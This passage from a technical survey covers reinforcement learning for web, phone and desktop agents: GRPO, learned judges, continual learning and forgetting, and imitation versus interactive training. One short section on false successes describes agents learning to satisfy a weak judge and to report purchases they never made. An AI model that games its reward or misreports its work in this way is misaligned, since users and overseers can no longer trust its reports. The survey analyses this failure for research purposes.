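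The new tasks explain most of WebRL's lead over DigiRL. Without them, WebRL completed 13 to 16 fewer tasks and was only slightly ahead of DigiRL. Adding this curriculum of new tasks to DigiRL also improved its results significantly, though it remained behind WebRL.

But the experiment doesn't show that the tasks have to come from failures. The full version practised on 4,000 different tasks and the reduced version on 500, so greater variety alone could explain the gain. A better test would compare WebRL's tasks with 4,000 others that GPT-4o wrote without seeing which tasks the agent had failed. Another useful test would train an agent to imitate successful recordings of all 4,000 tasks. The cloned agent learned from only about 40 kinds of scripted task, so its low score may be due to narrow data as much as to a weakness of imitation.

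### Errors in the judge and in the test

The new tasks have no automatic check, so WebRL depends for every reward on its judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The judge receives the instruction, the agent's actions and the code of the final page, and accepts the attempt if it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". Qi and colleagues trained it on 12,200 examples from tasks that did have an automatic check.

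The judge agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts, compared with 70.5% to 73.3% for three judges based on GPT-4 models. An error rate of about 20% can still put many failed attempts in the replay buffer. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and the judge mislabels a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures. The judge would accept 24 successes and 14 failures, so more than a third of the attempts in the buffer would be failures. WebRL improved the agent despite such errors, and a more accurate judge might improve it further.

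These errors can't directly inflate the test results, as errors by DigiRL's judge could, because WebArena-Lite's own checks determine the score. But those checks are sometimes wrong too. Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's runs under four conditions and found that in each, the checks had rejected 9 to 14 tasks the agent had completed, often because of the answer's format. Practice on these websites may teach an agent the expected format, so part of the gain over an untrained model may come from better formatting. Formatting is less likely to explain WebRL's lead over DigiRL, since both started from the same cloned agent.

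Other researchers have obtained somewhat different scores for WebRL. Wang and colleagues report 38.4%, and *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 46.1%. These scores correspond to 63 and 76 completed tasks, so a difference of a few tasks between WebRL and a later method is little evidence that either is better.

### The same websites in training and testing

WebRL trained and tested its agent on the same five websites. The test tasks were new, but some were close to the training tasks. One was to find the three best-selling products in January 2023, and several of the generated training tasks used the same best-sellers report with other dates. The score therefore measures how well the agent handles new requests on familiar sites, and it may be a poor guide to how the agent would do on an unfamiliar online shop.

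This familiarity seems to help a lot. In October 2026, Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a structured memory and written guidance for most of the tasks, and the automatic check accepted 51 of its 165 attempts. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had completed 70 after training with WebRL. GPT-5.5 is far more capable in general but had not practised on these sites. The comparison is rough because the two agents had different instructions, tools and step limits.

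WebArena's websites also keep the same design throughout training and testing. WebRL's results are therefore evidence that an agent can learn to recover from its own mistakes and handle a wider range of tasks, but not that it can cope with a redesigned interface. If the shop moved its best-sellers report to another menu, the agent might find it by exploring or keep clicking where the report used to be.

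## Training on live websites and desktops at larger scale

WebRL's agent practised on five imitation websites whose design never changed. Later systems train agents on a much larger scale, some using thousands of live websites or virtual machines. Their results are relevant to changed software only if the tests included websites or apps the agent had never practised on, and few tests clearly did.

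### Machines, tasks and rewards

Interactive training needs many copies of the software running at once. In simpler systems such as DigiRL's, one slow website can hold up the rest. *WebGym* describes a system in which each browser continues as soon as the model has chosen its next action. With 64 processors running the browsers, this system completed 1,800 attempts in 49 minutes, while the simpler design took 264 minutes. With 128 processors, it took 30 minutes, or 60 attempts per minute. That is about 17 times as fast as DigiRL with the same number of processors, although DigiRL ran whole emulated phones and WebGym used 24 powerful graphics processors for its model.

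*ComputerRL* (2025) trains desktop agents on thousands of virtual machines at once. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a shared pool of phones, browsers and Linux machines, in which a single training run uses hundreds to thousands of devices.

Such pools use up tasks quickly, so language models write many of the tasks. WebGym takes tasks from ten existing collections and uses GPT-4o to list the facts that a correct result must satisfy. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a prizewinner of the Chopin Competition. Its nine facts fall into three groups: the concert's eligibility, the pianist and the concert's details. GPT-4o created five easier tasks by keeping only some of the groups, such as finding the pianist's details alone. The training set has about 292,000 tasks on nearly 128,000 websites, though 20 websites account for half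 of the tasks.

For UI-Venus-1.5, a language model lists an app's functions and writes common tasks for them. Another model uses random screenshots from old recordings to suggest what a user might want to do on each screen.

A program can supply the reward when a task leaves a clear trace, such as a changed setting or a new file. Live websites rarely let a training system check for such traces, so a model has to judge success from screenshots and the agent's answer.

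### How GRPO compares attempts

WebAgent-R1 and UI-Venus-1.5 both learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers first used to train models on mathematics problems. Unlike DigiRL and WebRL, GRPO needs no network to estimate the chance of success, because the agent makes several attempts at the same task and the method compares each attempt's reward, R, with the others:

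A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an agent tries five times to buy the kettle and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ 1.22, and each failure −0.82. Training makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the three failures less likely.

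| Successes out of five | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

If all five attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. This happens even if the agent came much closer to succeeding in one attempt than in another, because the rewards are the same. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails all five 90% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent with a 30% chance.

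In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent with groups of five. Their system discards any group whose rewards are all the same and collects more until it has 48 useful groups. This concentrates training on tasks the agent completes only sometimes, much as WebRL's filter does. Without this rule, training was noticeably less stable.

UI-Venus-1.5 can also learn from a group in which every attempt succeeds, because its reward falls with the number of steps, T:

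reward for success = η^((T − T_min)/T_min)

Here T_min is the length of the shortest success in the group, and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.8, an eight-step purchase earns 1 and a sixteen-step purchase earns 0.8, so training favours the shorter route. This doesn't help when every attempt fails.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent opens the toaster advertisement, goes back and then buys the kettle, training makes the click on the advertisement more likely too. DigiRL's step filter would often drop that click. Useful clicks should appear more often in successes than in failures, but the difference only becomes clear over many groups of attempts. A crash in one attempt also counts against all the good clicks before it. OpenWebRL can leave out attempts spoiled by faults in its own equipment, which removes some of this noise.

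The method also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. In OpenWebRL, the loss stops pushing a word's probability up once it has risen by 28%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. For a word that starts at 10%, those thresholds are 12.8% and 8%.

### What was new in each test

The table shows success rates before and after interactive training.

| Agent | Test | Before | After | New in the test |
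|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent-R1, 8B | WebArena-Lite | 20.6% | 44.8% | Tasks only |
| OpenWebRL, 4B | Three live-web benchmarks | 52.0% | 68.4% | Tasks, with possible overlap in websites |
| UI-Venus-1.5, 8B | AndroidWorld | 63.5% | 72.7% | No apps reported as held out |
| WebGym, 8B | WebGym test set | 26.2% | 42.9% | Tasks and websites |

WebAgent-R1 trained on the 647 WebArena tasks that were not in the 165-task test set, with rewards from WebArena's own checks. It completed about four more test tasks than WebRL, too few to rank the two methods. But Wei and colleagues got this result without a critic, a store of old attempts, a trained judge or newly written tasks. Almost all of the gain came on GitLab and the two shop sites, which the agent had also used in training.

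WebAgent-R1 learns only from attempts by its current policy. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs out of an account and then has to edit the account's profile. If the stored attempts come from an older version of the agent that never logged out, they contain no example of logging back in.

OpenWebRL trains an agent on live websites, whose pages can change between attempts. The agent started as Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that can read screenshots. It first imitated 412 successful attempts by a much larger model of the same family, then made about 54,000 attempts of its own at roughly 2,200 tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

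| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After cloning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After GRPO | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| 235B model that supplied the recordings | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |

The small agent eventually outperformed the model it had imitated, so it must have learned something from its own attempts that it hadn't learned from the recordings. Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the tests, but they don't report removing websites. The agent may therefore have practised on some of the test sites, so its scores can't show how well it would do on unfamiliar sites.

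Part of OpenWebRL's success comes from the feedback its agent receives after each action. The system compares the page before and after the action and sends the agent a short message, for example that a click led to no visible navigation. Without these messages, agents scored 5 to 8 points lower on the three benchmarks. The messages help with a weakness of cloned agents, which have little reason to check whether their last action worked. During training, the share of steps in which the agent wrote about a captcha, a denied request or a similar obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. These percentages come from matching key phrases, so they don't show whether the agent dealt with obstacles better.

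The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* explains why its developers added live practice. They had first used reinforcement learning on stored recordings, rewarding each action that matched the recorded one. On both phone and web tasks, the share of correct steps kept rising, while the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell. The developers conclude that rewards for single steps don't teach an agent to combine those steps into a completed task. Overfitting to the recordings could produce the same pattern, but in either case the share of correct steps was no longer a useful guide to task completion.

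Live practice then raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 9.2 percentage points, or about 11 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. A smaller version gained 14.5 points and a larger one 7.5. This stage also added new tasks and more training, so the gains can't be attributed to interaction alone. AndroidWorld uses 20 apps, and the developers don't describe keeping any of them out of training, so the gains may partly reflect practice in the apps used for the test.

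*WebGym* has the most relevant test for changed software. Each of its 1,167 test tasks is on a different website, and the developers removed every training task on those sites. Practice on other websites raised the agent's success rate by 16.7 points, so some of what it learned must carry over to pages it had never practised on.

The variety of websites seems to matter. When the researchers removed half of the subject areas from training, the agent's best score was 31.0% instead of 34.5%. About 150,000 tasks remained, far more than the 36,000 attempts, so a shortage of new tasks doesn't explain the lower score. This is consistent with the TimeWarp results on training with several versions.

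Cutting the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30 also raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%. The researchers suggest that a tight limit favours attempts in which the agent makes good decisions early over those in which it succeeds after a long search. They also excluded from training any step that left the screen unchanged, even in a successful attempt, so the agent wouldn't learn to repeat useless clicks.

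These scores are probably a little too high, because each is an agent's peak result on the test set, and GPT-4o judged the agents in both training and testing. A redesign also poses a slightly different problem from a new website, because the agent may have habits from the old version, such as clicking where a button used to be. WebGym is therefore good evidence that broad practice teaches general skills, but only indirect evidence that it prevents failures after a redesign.

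### Desktop agents and unfamiliar programs

Desktop systems use much the same methods. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning over many steps in isolated virtual computers. It scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Terminal Bench, which test software engineering. Its developers conclude that their training methods transfer to other kinds of task, but these scores are little evidence of whether a desktop agent can find a command after a menu has moved.

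ComputerRL's agent can call a program's functions directly as well as click and type. A direct call to change a spreadsheet cell still works if a redesign moves the buttons, so this ability could protect an agent from some redesigns however it was trained. It won't help if an update changes the function itself.

*ComputerSD* (2026) tested agents on desktop tasks from categories held out of training, and on Windows. Its method supplements the final reward with guidance on individual words. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 5.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the held-out categories and 1.2 points higher on Windows. Both methods learned through live interaction, so the comparison shows that better feedback can help in unfamiliar settings, but it doesn't measure how much interaction adds to cloning.

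### Why training usually begins with cloning

An agent that is new to these tasks almost never earns a reward. When Wei and colleagues used GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model without first training it to imitate recordings, its success rate started at 6.1% and ended slightly lower. The model often left out part of an action, such as the element to click, so it rarely completed a task. If its chance of success were 6.1% on every task, 73% of groups of five attempts would contain only failures. After imitation training, the same model started GRPO at 20.0% and reached 33.9%.

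Whether a model needs cloning depends on what it can already do. OpenWebRL's starting model completed 39.3% of tasks without any extra recordings. GRPO improved it, but it stayed about 10 points behind the version that began with cloning. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, this training added 2.3 points to the original model and 22.3 to the cloned one. WebGym skipped the cloning stage, but its starting model had already learned from web data.

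However, more imitation isn't always better. When Yang and colleagues increased the recordings from about 400 to 1,900, the agent stopped improving sooner and finished with a lower score. They suspect that heavy imitation makes a policy harder to change, though they had also selected the larger set less carefully. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues used recordings with long passages of reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model started better, at 24.5%, but GRPO then raised it only to 30.3%. When an agent gives nearly all its probability to one response, training has few alternatives to compare.

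A policy can also become too predictable during reinforcement learning. To counter this, ComputerRL alternates reinforcement learning with further supervised training, and reports that this lets the agent keep improving for longer.

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) examined how to divide a computing budget between imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, saved copies at different points, and continued training those copies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeatedly resampled the results from 240 configurations to estimate which settings mattered and how much of the variation was due to chance.

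The best division spent about a third of the computing budget on training with the larger model's recordings and the rest on reinforcement learning. It raised success on MiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simplified web pages, by 6 points. On the harder WorkArena, it closed 60% of the gap to GPT-4o. It also cut graphics processor costs by 45%. The one-third figure comes from one pair of models, so a developer with a stronger starting model might need less training on recordings.

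### Rare rewards and false successes

Cloning reduces the problem of rare rewards, but long tasks can still produce group after group of failed attempts. One solution is to judge each step. In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent with a second model that compares the screens before and after each action and scores whether the action helped. The agent completed 17.1% of tasks in a mobile benchmark, compared with 14.5% when trained with ordinary GRPO. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) uses one model to judge every step on virtual iPhones and a stronger one to judge the final result.

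Every extra judgement is another chance for error, and GRPO can magnify the effect of a false success. Suppose all five attempts to buy a kettle fail, but the judge accepts one because the agent wrote that the order was complete. The agent should learn nothing from this group, but the false success gets an advantage of 2.0, the highest possible in a group of five, so the agent learns to report orders it hasn't placed.

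These errors matter most on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures, about 7% of attempts earn a reward, and about 70% of those are failures.

Yang and colleagues found that an agent can learn to satisfy a weak judge without completing its tasks. With the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent's training reward rose higher than with GPT-4.1, but its success in tests was much lower. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts. This judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, and the agent trained with it averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1. It also saved about $545 per training run.

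WebGym's lists of required facts also make judges stricter. On 80 human-checked attempts, the lists made verdicts more accurate overall, but GPT-4o rejected more successful attempts. This tradeoff is often worthwhile in training, because wrongly rejecting an attempt mostly wastes time, which does less harm than teaching the agent bad behaviour by accepting a failed one. It is less favourable in GRPO, where a wrongly rejected attempt also makes good actions less likely.

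### When attempts disturb each other

Parallel attempts can also interfere with one another. Suppose one agent has to report the price of a kettle while another, on the same server, has to change it. The first agent may read the price correctly and still fail because the second has already changed it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *WEBSERV* that WebAgent-R1's browsers share a web server in this way. Each browser has its own login, but they all use the same shop database.

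WEBSERV gives each attempt its own copy of the website. Each copy stores only the parts of the disk that the agent changes and reads everything else from the original. A copy of the shopping site starts in 1.8 seconds instead of 9.0 and takes up 28 megabytes of disk space instead of nearly 7 gigabytes. Two hundred copies take up about 5.5 gigabytes instead of 1,350. Each copy still needs about as much memory as before.

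Lu and colleagues used this system to train two models on the sites from WebArena that agents can modify. Imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the smaller model's success rate from 24.5% to 54.1%, and GRPO then added only 3.2 points. The larger model gained 3.6 points from GRPO, reaching 61.8%. Each gain from GRPO is about four of the 110 test tasks, so it could be due to chance. The researchers didn't train the same models on a shared server, so the results don't show how much separate copies improve learning.

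Developers can't copy a live commercial website this way. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of OpenWebRL's failures and attributed 51 to blocked access and other problems with the environment, and 27 to poor reasoning or losing track of the user's requirements. They used a paid browser service that solves captchas for their main results. Tang and colleagues had to write tasks for physical phones by hand and use a model to judge the results, because a program can't inspect the phone's internal state. A program can inspect an emulator's state, but emulators often become unstable in long training runs, so ClawGUI keeps spare ones ready.

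Developers usually respond by making the software more reliable. WEBSERV waits until a page has no unfinished network requests before showing it to the agent, and OpenWebRL retries failed connections and can avoid websites that repeatedly block it. These measures make rewards more trustworthy, but they remove some of the half-loaded pages and failed requests that an agent will meet in ordinary use. As Gan and colleagues found, practice without pop-ups does little to prepare a phone agent for them.

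## Retraining an agent as its software is updated

An agent trained interactively, through live attempts, can go out of date just like one trained on recordings. Its policy stays the same after the developer stops training and releases the agent, while the websites and programs it uses keep changing. To keep the agent up to date, the developer can continue training it or give it new information while it works.

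### A frozen agent and an updated one

Bai and colleagues trained a phone agent with DigiRL on task attempts from 1 to 3 June 2024. From 7 to 11 June, they left one copy unchanged and updated another with fresh attempts. On Web Shopping tasks, the unchanged copy gradually got worse, while the updated copy maintained its performance. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in the websites and apps.

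They plot the decline without stating its size or how many runs it is based on, and success rates are noisy. If an agent's true success rate fell from 67% to 57%, a developer would need about 190 attempts before the fall and 190 after for the difference to be twice its standard error. The updated copy also had more practice, which might have helped it even on unchanged websites. The experiment suggests that an agent can start to go out of date within days, but it covered only a few days and one kind of task, so it can't show how fast this usually happens. Retraining also can't fix every change. When Newegg's website began to block the agent, more practice wouldn't have restored access.

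### Learning a program without human data

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, introduced ACuRL, a method for training an agent in a new or changed program without human demonstrations. It has five steps:

1. The agent explores the program freely, trying its menus and functions. It also looks through documents, slides or emails from the web, with instructions not to change them.
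2. GPT-5 uses records of this exploration to write 256 tasks.
3. The agent attempts the tasks, and an automatic judge decides whether each attempt succeeded.
4. GRPO updates the agent, using eight attempts at each task.
5. The system measures the agent's success on each task, and GPT-5 writes new tasks to match. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for three rounds.

If the agent succeeds in more than 70% of its attempts at a task, GPT-5 writes harder versions. If it succeeds in fewer than 30%, GPT-5 splits the task into simpler parts. For success rates between 30% and 70%, GPT-5 writes tasks that use the same skills in other situations. This keeps most tasks at a level where some attempts succeed and others fail, a mix that GRPO needs in order to learn.

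In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, one first-round task was to give the header cells a light grey background. A third-round task was to sort a table by region in a custom order while keeping each row intact.

The judge, CUAJudge, lists what the task requires, picks out the relevant screenshots and compares the program's state before and after the attempt. It must cite evidence for each requirement. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 93.7% of 288 training attempts, but in the second round about one in nine of the attempts it accepted had failed.

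The table shows percentage success rates before and after training. Xue and colleagues trained a separate copy of each agent for each program.

| Program | Test tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B before | UI-TARS-1.5-7B after | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 107 | 31.1 | 40.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 24.2 |
| Writer (documents) | 83 | 15.7 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 30.1 |
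| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 35.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 80.0 |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 31 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 33 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 18.2 |

Both agents improved in all six programs, which is stronger evidence than any single row. The largest gain, Qwen's 28.9 points in Thunderbird, amounts to about four tasks.

A further test on Impress included a comparison that the WebRL experiments lacked. After three rounds, UI-TARS had a success rate of 32.6% when it kept practising its first-round tasks, 36.4% when it practised new tasks that GPT-5 wrote without knowing the agent's results, and 40.7% when it practised tasks matched to those results. Greater variety and better matching each seem to account for about half of the gain.

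### Retraining after a change

Xue and colleagues tested an agent on Calc in four unfamiliar settings: the latest version (LibreOffice 26), an older version with a very different interface (LibreOffice 4), Windows instead of Ubuntu, and a lower screen resolution. Without retraining, success fell by up to 51% of its original level. Three rounds of retraining with ACuRL then raised it by up to 145% in the other versions and on Windows, and by up to 77% at the lower resolution.

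These relative figures make small numbers look large. Qwen completed 15.3% of Calc tasks in the usual setting. A 51% fall from there would leave 7.5%, and a 145% rise would bring that to 18.4%, a gain of about 12 of the 107 tasks. For UI-TARS, the same percentages would mean a gain of about five tasks.

Practice in the unchanged version of Calc also raised Qwen's success rate by 58% and UI-TARS's by 38%. Much of the improvement after a change may therefore come from learning to use spreadsheets rather than adapting to the new interface. A better test would first train an agent to use the old version well, then measure how much practice it needed to regain that level in the new one.

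### Adapting and forgetting

Training an agent for one program can make it worse at another, because the same weights serve both. Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual GUI Agent Learning over Application Streams*, describe the problem with an approximation:

L_old(θ − ηg) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old(θ) · g

L_old is the loss on the old program, and θ is the model's weights. The gradient g is the direction in which the loss on the new program rises fastest, so training moves the weights a step of size η in the opposite direction. If the two programs' gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the old program rises.

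Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss gradient is (1, 0) on the old program and (−0.5, 1) on the new one. A training step on the new program with learning rate η = 0.1 raises the old program's loss by about 0.05. A smaller step would raise the old loss less, but the agent would learn the new program more slowly.

Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, but some of their agents did lose skills. UI-TARS originally completed 31.1% of Impress tasks. Its score rose to 40.7% after training on that program, then fell to 36.7% after further training on KAlgebra and 33.9% after Calc, losing about seven of the ten points it had gained. Its Calc score ended at 6.6%, almost exactly where it had started. Qwen kept more of its Impress gains. It originally completed 27.0% of the tasks, reached 39.2% at its best, and still completed 37.3% after learning four more programs.

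Shang and colleagues found larger losses when they trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on eight desktop programs in turn, using reinforcement learning on OSWorld tasks. Its success rate in the media player VLC fell from 37.3% to 21.6% after six more programs, then recovered to 31.4% after the eighth. Each of these rates comes from only 51 runs (17 tasks, three runs each), so they represent 19, 11 and 16 successes. In Writer, success fell from 47.6% to 33.3% and ended at 38.1%, but in Thunderbird it rose from 42.2% to 53.3%. The VLC score also rose when the agent learned VS Code and the image editor GIMP right after VLC, so forgetting seems to depend on which programs come next.

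One remedy is to have the agent practise old tasks while it learns new ones, as WebRL does with its replay buffer. After training on three programs, this raised the agent's overall success rate from 37.7% to 44.0%. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier programs raised it to 44.8%.

Shang and colleagues' own method reached 50.3%. After training on each program, it marks the 2% of neurons in the relevant layers that were most active. During later training, it freezes marked neurons that the new program hardly uses. The others can still change, but not in the directions earlier training moved them. In the two-weight example, if earlier training had moved the first weight, the update would shrink from (−0.5, 1) to (0, 1), which leaves the old loss roughly unchanged. The method added only 1% to training time. After all eight programs, its success rate was 42.7%, against 37.3%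 for ordinary training. Part of that lead came from learning new programs better, not from forgetting less.

The training method also affects how much an agent forgets. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, divided recordings from *AndroidControl* into seven groups of apps, such as shopping and travel, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on one group after another. They measured forgetting as

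(1/(N − 1)) Σ (A_N,k − A_k,k)

Here N is the number of groups, A_k,k is the accuracy on group k just after training on it, and A_N,k is the accuracy on that group at the end. The sum covers every group except the last, and a negative result means the agent forgot.

| Training | Final step accuracy | Change on earlier groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 76.9% | −5.73 |
| Cloning with 5% of the old recordings | 79.8% | −3.11 |
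| Cloning with a penalty for changing the policy | 80.8% | −1.01 |
| GRPO with the same penalty | 81.5% | −0.62 |
| CGL, which combines cloning and GRPO | 82.3% | −0.02 |
| Cloning on all groups together | 83.5% | – |

Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than imitation does. But adding the penalty to cloning removed most of the difference. Plain cloning also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which by itself would tend to change the weights more. The best result came from cloning on all seven groups together, so a developer who keeps the old recordings and can retrain on everything may avoid much of the problem. These scores come from recorded screens, so they don't measure how many tasks the agents could complete in live apps.

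Updating a program also differs from moving to a different one. If everyone switches to the new version of an online shop, an agent loses nothing by forgetting where the old "Pay" button was. Forgetting matters if some users still have the old version, or if retraining damages skills the agent needs elsewhere. The models in TimeWarp got worse at one version of its sites after training on another.

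### What an update requires

A developer first has to notice that the software has changed. A desktop program has a version number, but a website can change without notice. Comparing saved pages with current ones would raise many false alarms, because prices and products change every day and many redesigns don't affect the agent. Regularly running the agent on test tasks shows whether it still works, but this requires many tasks and therefore a lot of time. With 64 processors running DigiRL's emulators, 190 attempts take nearly two hours.

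The agent then needs somewhere safe to practise, because, as Xue and colleagues warn, a computer-use agent could accidentally change or delete a user's files. ACuRL's updates used 28,800 attempts per program. Xue and colleagues ran 128 virtual machines on a server with 96 processor cores and trained the model on eight H100 processors. Model calls for writing and judging tasks cost about $138 per program, not counting the hardware. This approach works for programs that a developer can install. The owner of an online shop could let an agent practise on a new design before releasing the design, but an outside developer usually can't copy the site.

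The developer has to check the updated agent on old tasks as well as new ones, and keep the previous weights in case the update made the agent worse. Small tests can miss a drop in performance. Xue and colleagues tested on 15 email tasks, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. The checks may also need updating if they depend on finding a setting or file that the new version of the software stores elsewhere.

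### Adapting without retraining

Giving an agent instructions at run time avoids most of these drawbacks, and removing the instructions restores the original agent. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-5 mini access to video tutorials without retraining it. Their system searches YouTube for videos about the task, uses a vision model to identify the clicks and typing, and divides each video into short demonstrations. Before each action, the agent chooses the most useful demonstration, or none.

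The videos raised success on 361 OSWorld tasks from 41.0% to 43.1%, a gain of about eight tasks. On WebArena, with videos made for its websites, success rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. But written tutorials lowered the OSWorld score to 39.0%. Of the 211 tasks with relevant videos, the agent completed 46.8% without help, 50.3% with short demonstrations, and 45.8% when it received a whole video at once. Extra instructions can therefore help an agent or distract it.

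The software in these tests hadn't changed. After a redesign, old tutorials may show buttons that no longer exist, and nobody may have made new ones yet. An agent can instead explore the new version and write its own instructions. Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, use such instructions to adjust the model without training it on the new interface. They first train an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, for each familiar version of a site. When a new version appears, an agent explores it briefly and writes a short manual. A small network reads the manual and mixes the adapters:

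ΔW = c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + … + c_KΔW_K

Each ΔW on the right is one adapter's change to the weights. The shares c₁ to c_K add up to 1, so a new design that resembles two familiar ones might get 70% of one adapter and 30% of the other.

On TimeWarp versions left out of training, Qwen-3.5 4B scored 3.2 points higher with this mixture of adapters than with the other methods tested, which included putting information in the prompt and ordinary adapters. On unfamiliar kinds of site, the average lead was 8.3 points. The mixture can draw only on what the adapters have learned, so it may not help if the new checkout adds a step that no earlier version had.

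An agent can also learn from its ordinary work. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) describes an agent that updates its weights after single attempts at recurring tasks, with other models judging the results. On web tasks, the agent did better than two methods that store written lessons and add them to the prompt, but on phone tasks it was only about as good as one of them. The benchmark tasks were repeated three times, so the benefit in everyday use would depend on how often people ask for the same thing. Learning this way doesn't require a separate practice copy of the software, but if the agent works in a real account, its mistakes have real consequences. Another advantage of written lessons is that a developer can read them and delete outdated ones.

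## Whether the fault lies in imitation or in narrow data

Live practice usually improves an agent trained on recordings, but researchers disagree about why. Some blame imitation itself, because an agent that only copies an expert never learns where its own mistakes lead. Others blame the recordings, which may be too few, repeatedly show the same design, or leave out the expert's reasoning. If the recordings are at fault, developers can make agents more reliable by collecting better ones, but if the fault lies in imitation, agents will need to practice on live software however many recordings exist.

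### A changed rule

The best-known evidence against imitation comes from a card game and a navigation task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave an 11-billion-parameter model some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each.

In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

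| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. Before training, the model solved 23.6% of games with red cards. After training on black cards, it solved 13.7% of them if trained by SFT and 41.2% if trained by reinforcement learning.

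Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both trained on a single rule, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation. But most of the gap in text navigation comes from the SFT model's 79.5-point drop, since reinforcement learning added only 11 points. The main puzzle is why a model that could navigate stopped following a rule printed in its prompt. A shopping agent would make the same kind of mistake if it kept looking for "Pay" after the button had changed to "Place order".

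Without any SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too long and disorganised. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's performance under the new rule. Heavy cloning may therefore leave an agent with habits that later reinforcement learning doesn't remove.

### Varied instructions and written reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced the collapse to instructions that never changed during training. They tested models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then had to use others, such as "1" for up.

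In one Sokoban test, the prompt specified numbers for the moves, but the game accepted only the old words. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on correct moves solved 93% of these puzzles, but none of the puzzles that actually required new commands. After training, it could still play Sokoban but did not follow the instructions about which commands to use.

The researchers then gave the four directions new, randomly chosen names in each training example. They also trained models on written reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

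| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, unfamiliar symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values of 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed instructions | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 7 |
| Reasoning, fixed instructions | 100 | 22 | 28 | 86 |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 100 | 40 | 89 |
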